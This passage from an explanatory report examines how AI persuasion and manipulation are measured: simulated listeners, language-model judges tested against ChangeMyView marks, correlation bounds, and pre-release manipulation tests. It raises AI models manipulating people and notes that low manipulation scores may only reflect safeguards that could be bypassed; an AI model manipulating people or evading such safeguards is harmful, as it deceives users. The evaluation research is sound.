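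This pattern is tentative because it rests on only eight methods. The researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping the methods, and none was statistically significant after they corrected for trying so many. Removing either capability or refusals also eliminated about two-thirds of the difference between rational and manipulative tasks. Every method used the same listener and the same judge, so the main comparison could not show how much those choices matter.

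### The choice of simulated listener

The choice of listener can greatly affect the results. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tested five leading language models and a deliberately naive persuader that only stated in every turn that the proposition was true (or false). With two kinds of listener, both created by giving instructions to an ordinary language model, the naive persuader ranked second out of six with one and first with the other. In one conversation about internet censorship, the naive persuader moved the listener by 89 points out of 100, whereas GPT-5's arguments moved it by less than one.

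Moore and colleagues also built a listener that keeps an explicit record of related beliefs and adjusts them a little after each argument. With this listener, the naive persuader came last, and Gemini 3.1 Pro looked much less persuasive than it did with the other two listeners. These results seem more realistic, but the evidence that this listener behaves like a person is mixed. A language model rated its conversations about as human-like as real ones (81 and 80 out of 100) and those of the ordinary listeners at about 64. But when the researchers compared all three listeners with real people who had started from similar beliefs on one topic, the listeners had almost identical average errors (0.143 to 0.145).

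Dementaviciute and colleagues found their rankings more stable. When they repeated two methods with a different language model as the listener, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. In the meat task, however, rankings from a listener playing an easily persuaded person correlated at −0.30 with those from a listener playing a stubborn person. The listener's character may therefore affect the rankings as much as the choice of model does.

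### Arguments that changed a real person's mind

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested language models against recorded changes of opinion on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite replies and publicly mark any reply that changes their view. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned the mark. The researchers then had eight language models play the author of each post and report whether each reply had changed their mind.

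The models were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.08 to 0.18. The forum's marks are an imperfect measure of AME, since people may change their minds without saying so. It may also be very hard for anyone to guess whether a stranger was persuaded. But the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the people, so the unpredictability of people does not fully explain the low accuracy. The models share some errors, which averaging the judgments of several models would not remove.

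One error the models shared was giving too much weight to signs of credibility, such as expertise, personal experience or an authoritative source. Replies that combined these with reasoning and emotion succeeded 57% of the time, but the models accepted 66% of them on average. The models also seemed to undervalue purely emotional replies, accepting 24% when 42% had succeeded, although only about 1% of replies were purely emotional. People responded better to replies that brought in new material, while the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post.

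Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found a related preference in 13 open models that had to choose between conflicting facts. The models favoured information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this. Hovland and Weiss showed that people also respond to credible sources, so an automated judge errs when it gives credibility more or less weight than people do. A judge that gives it more weight could overrate a chatbot that cites an authority in every answer.

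The models' judgments also depended on the instructions. When Chen and colleagues asked them to predict the author's reaction as outside observers instead of responding as the author, all eight judged fewer replies persuasive. Half of the replies had actually succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of them as the author, but as an observer it predicted that about 20% would succeed.

### A judge that reads the listener's reply

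Another test using the same forum seems to contradict these results. In *Ψ-Bench*, Han, Du and colleagues (2026) had the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 score the persuasive effect of real conversations, and compared its scores with the marks people had awarded. The AUC was 96%, which means a randomly chosen successful conversation would score higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one about 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

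The judge was instructed to work out the effect from the listener's own replies, so it could use any reply in which the listener conceded the point. That is a much easier task than the one given to the models in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, which had to predict the reaction from only the post and the argument.

Another result in *Ψ-Bench* confirms this. When a simulated listener wrote the last reply in place of the real person, the AUC fell to 66.9% with a description of the person's character and 60.5% without one. The benchmark uses simulated listeners to test models, so these lower figures are more relevant to its scores than the 96%. *Ψ-Bench* also compared simulated listeners with five real people in 50 conversations, and the scores correlated at 0.45 to 0.50. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small. The 96% AUC supports a more limited use, in which people talk to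 a chatbot and a language model reads the transcripts to record who said they had changed their minds.

### Evidence needed before a score replaces people

Before using an automated score in place of human ratings, researchers should show that messages with higher scores also get higher average ratings from many people. They should test this on messages and topics not used to build the scorer, comparing messages within each topic. They should also check for consistent biases, such as a preference for long answers or for models from the judge's own developer. Dementaviciute and colleagues could compare their judge with published human verdicts for only one method, and it agreed with 77% of those verdicts.

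Even a score that passed this test might not predict persuasion. If *J* is the automated score of a message, *P* is its average human rating and *A* is its actual effect, the correlations must satisfy

$$r_{JP}\,r_{PA}-\sqrt{(1-r_{JP}^2)(1-r_{PA}^2)}\;\le\; r_{JA}\;\le\; r_{JP}\,r_{PA}+\sqrt{(1-r_{JP}^2)(1-r_{PA}^2)}$$

If a language model's scores correlate at 0.8 with human ratings of persuasiveness, and those ratings correlate at 0.5 with actual persuasion, the correlation between the scores and actual persuasion could be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92. The scores might predict which messages people call persuasive but not which ones persuade them, or they might predict persuasion better than the ratings do. Researchers can find out only by comparing the scores directly with changes in people's opinions or behaviour, and human ratings need the same test.

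A developer who wants to rank models rather than messages needs to measure how well several models persuade real people, then check whether the automated ranking matches. Comparing four or five models would show very little, since even with fifteen the standard error of a rank correlation is about 0.27 when the true value is near zero. A match on harmless tasks would not validate a test of manipulation, because model rankings on the two kinds of task barely agree. Researchers can test some harmful persuasion on people, as Costello and colleagues did with conspiracy theories.

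These problems matter for decisions about whether to release a model. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess their most capable models for harmful manipulation, and some developers already test for it before release. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five rational tasks and among the bottom two on all three reliable manipulation tasks. Its low manipulation scores may reflect good safeguards, but they don't show that it would be bad at manipulation if someone bypassed them.

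Dementaviciute and colleagues therefore recommend using several tasks that suit the risk, and reporting refusals separately from success. Developers can also measure ability more directly by testing a model before its final safety training, as OpenAI has done. That would separate the model's ability from its tendency to refuse, but a developer would still need evidence from people to know how many people the model could persuade.
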